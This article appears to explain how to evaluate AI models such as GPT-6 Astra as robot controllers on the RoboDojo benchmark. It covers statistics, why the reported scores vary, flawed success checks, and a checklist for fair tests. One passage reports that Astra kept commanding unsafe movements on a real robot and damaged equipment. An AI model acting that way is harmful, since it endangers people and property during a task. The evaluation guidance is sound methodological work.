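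Two controllers are easier to compare on the same scenes, because only the scenes that exactly one of them solves count towards the comparison. If the controllers were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that solves such a scene. With five such scenes, one controller or the other would solve all of them by chance about 6% of the time, and with six, about 3%. A test therefore needs at least six such scenes to pass the usual 5% threshold, and with exactly six, the same controller must solve them all.

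### Why one model has so many RoboDojo scores

GPT-6 Astra's published success rates on RoboDojo run from about 16% to 82%, all from tests in September and October 2026.

| Source | Tasks | Set-up | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All 42, with 2,100 episodes | Direct control, no depth, 100 calls | 22.5% |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | Average over task groups | Direct control, one pose per decision | 15.6% |
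| The same | Average over task groups | Demonstrations and up to ten times the steps | 81.9% |
| *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* | All 42, with 2,100 episodes | A different set of tools, no depth | 51.6% |
| Ge and colleagues | 5, with 25 episodes | Direct control | 16% |
| The same | The same | Ready-made tools | 52% |

The choice of tasks explains part of the spread. On the public leaderboard, Astra with Zhang and colleagues' software averaged 34.4% on the five tasks that Ge and colleagues picked, compared with 22.5% on all 42. It stacked blocks in 88% of episodes but never managed to swap two blocks. The ten tasks in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* also seem to be easier than average. The VLA π0.5 would succeed in 15.7% of episodes on them, compared with 6.9% on the whole benchmark.

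Chance also affects measured success rates. Ge and colleagues measured 16% for direct control on the same five tasks where the leaderboard shows 34.4%. Their figure represents four successes in 25 episodes, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%, so the two results may not conflict. The step limits and the software also differed.

Tools make a larger difference. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Astra sorted objects into classes in 98% of episodes with that system's tools and 56% under direct control. It stacked blocks in an instructed order in 100% of episodes with the tools and 40% under direct control, and picked a moving object from a conveyor in 34% with the tools and 4% under direct control.

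Some reports quote RoboDojo's Score, which gives partial credit, instead of the success rate. Zhang and colleagues' run has a Score of 28.97 and a success rate of 22.48%, so a reader who compares one report's Score with another's success rate could mistake the difference between the measures for progress.

### The success check and the real robot

Even a precise success rate is misleading if the check behind it is wrong. In one simulated household task, the agent has to cook bacon, and the program counts the bacon as cooked once it has been hot enough, so burned bacon passes. In another benchmark, the robot has to put three condiments in a box and fails if two of the bottles aren't upright, which the instruction never mentions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, which gives both examples, proposes judging the whole episode instead of the final state. The refrigerator that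 Astra left open in the simulated kitchen was closed by the end of the episode, so a check of the final state would have missed the mistake. A better rule would require the robot to close the door within a minute of opening it.

On a real robot, a person usually has to judge whether the task succeeded. Models that judge success from images are not yet a good substitute. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, the best model in one study cited by the same report reached only 60% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

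Simulated scores also leave out damage. After Astra beat all 40 trained policies on the simulated leaderboard, Zhang and colleagues began testing it on a real robot. The model kept commanding unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. They stopped the tests early, so they had no complete real-world score to publish.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

To fairly compare two controllers, such as a frozen program and direct control by the same model, testers should settle the following points before the first scored attempt and report them afterwards.

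- Name the model, its reasoning effort, the harness and the month, and list the software between the model and the motors.
- Use the same tasks and the same starting scenes for both controllers, choose them in advance, and publish the result for each task.
- List everything each controller receives: cameras, depth, object positions, demonstrations, task descriptions, and any signal that it has succeeded.
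- Count practice episodes and resets. Report success on the first attempt separately, and score a program only on scenes its author never saw.
- Run at least one test with the clock going. Give the delay per decision and per episode, the age of the picture behind each action, and what the robot does while it waits.
- Give both controllers the same limits on steps, calls and minutes, or show how success changes as the limit rises.
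- Decide how many attempts to make before starting, include crashes and timeouts, and print the range next to the percentage.
- Let a person or a separate program judge success, after the objects have come to rest. Count collisions, dropped objects and emergency stops as well.
- Record the authoring time for programs and tools, including the practice runs. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent needed 72 minutes of computing and 262,000 output tokens to complete an air-fryer task on a real arm for the first time, for 3 minutes of robot motion. Later runs needed no model to choose the movements, so the cost per run depends on how often the task comes back.
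- Record tokens and money for all attempts. In *Embodied First Exam*, a Standard attempt by Astra cost $27 on average at list prices, about four times as much as one by Opus 5.5, and for every agent the typical failed attempt cost more than the typical successful one.
- Write down all human help: hints during a run, advice on where to grip, hand-written routines, objects put back on the table, and the hours an engineer spent steering the agent that wrote the tools.
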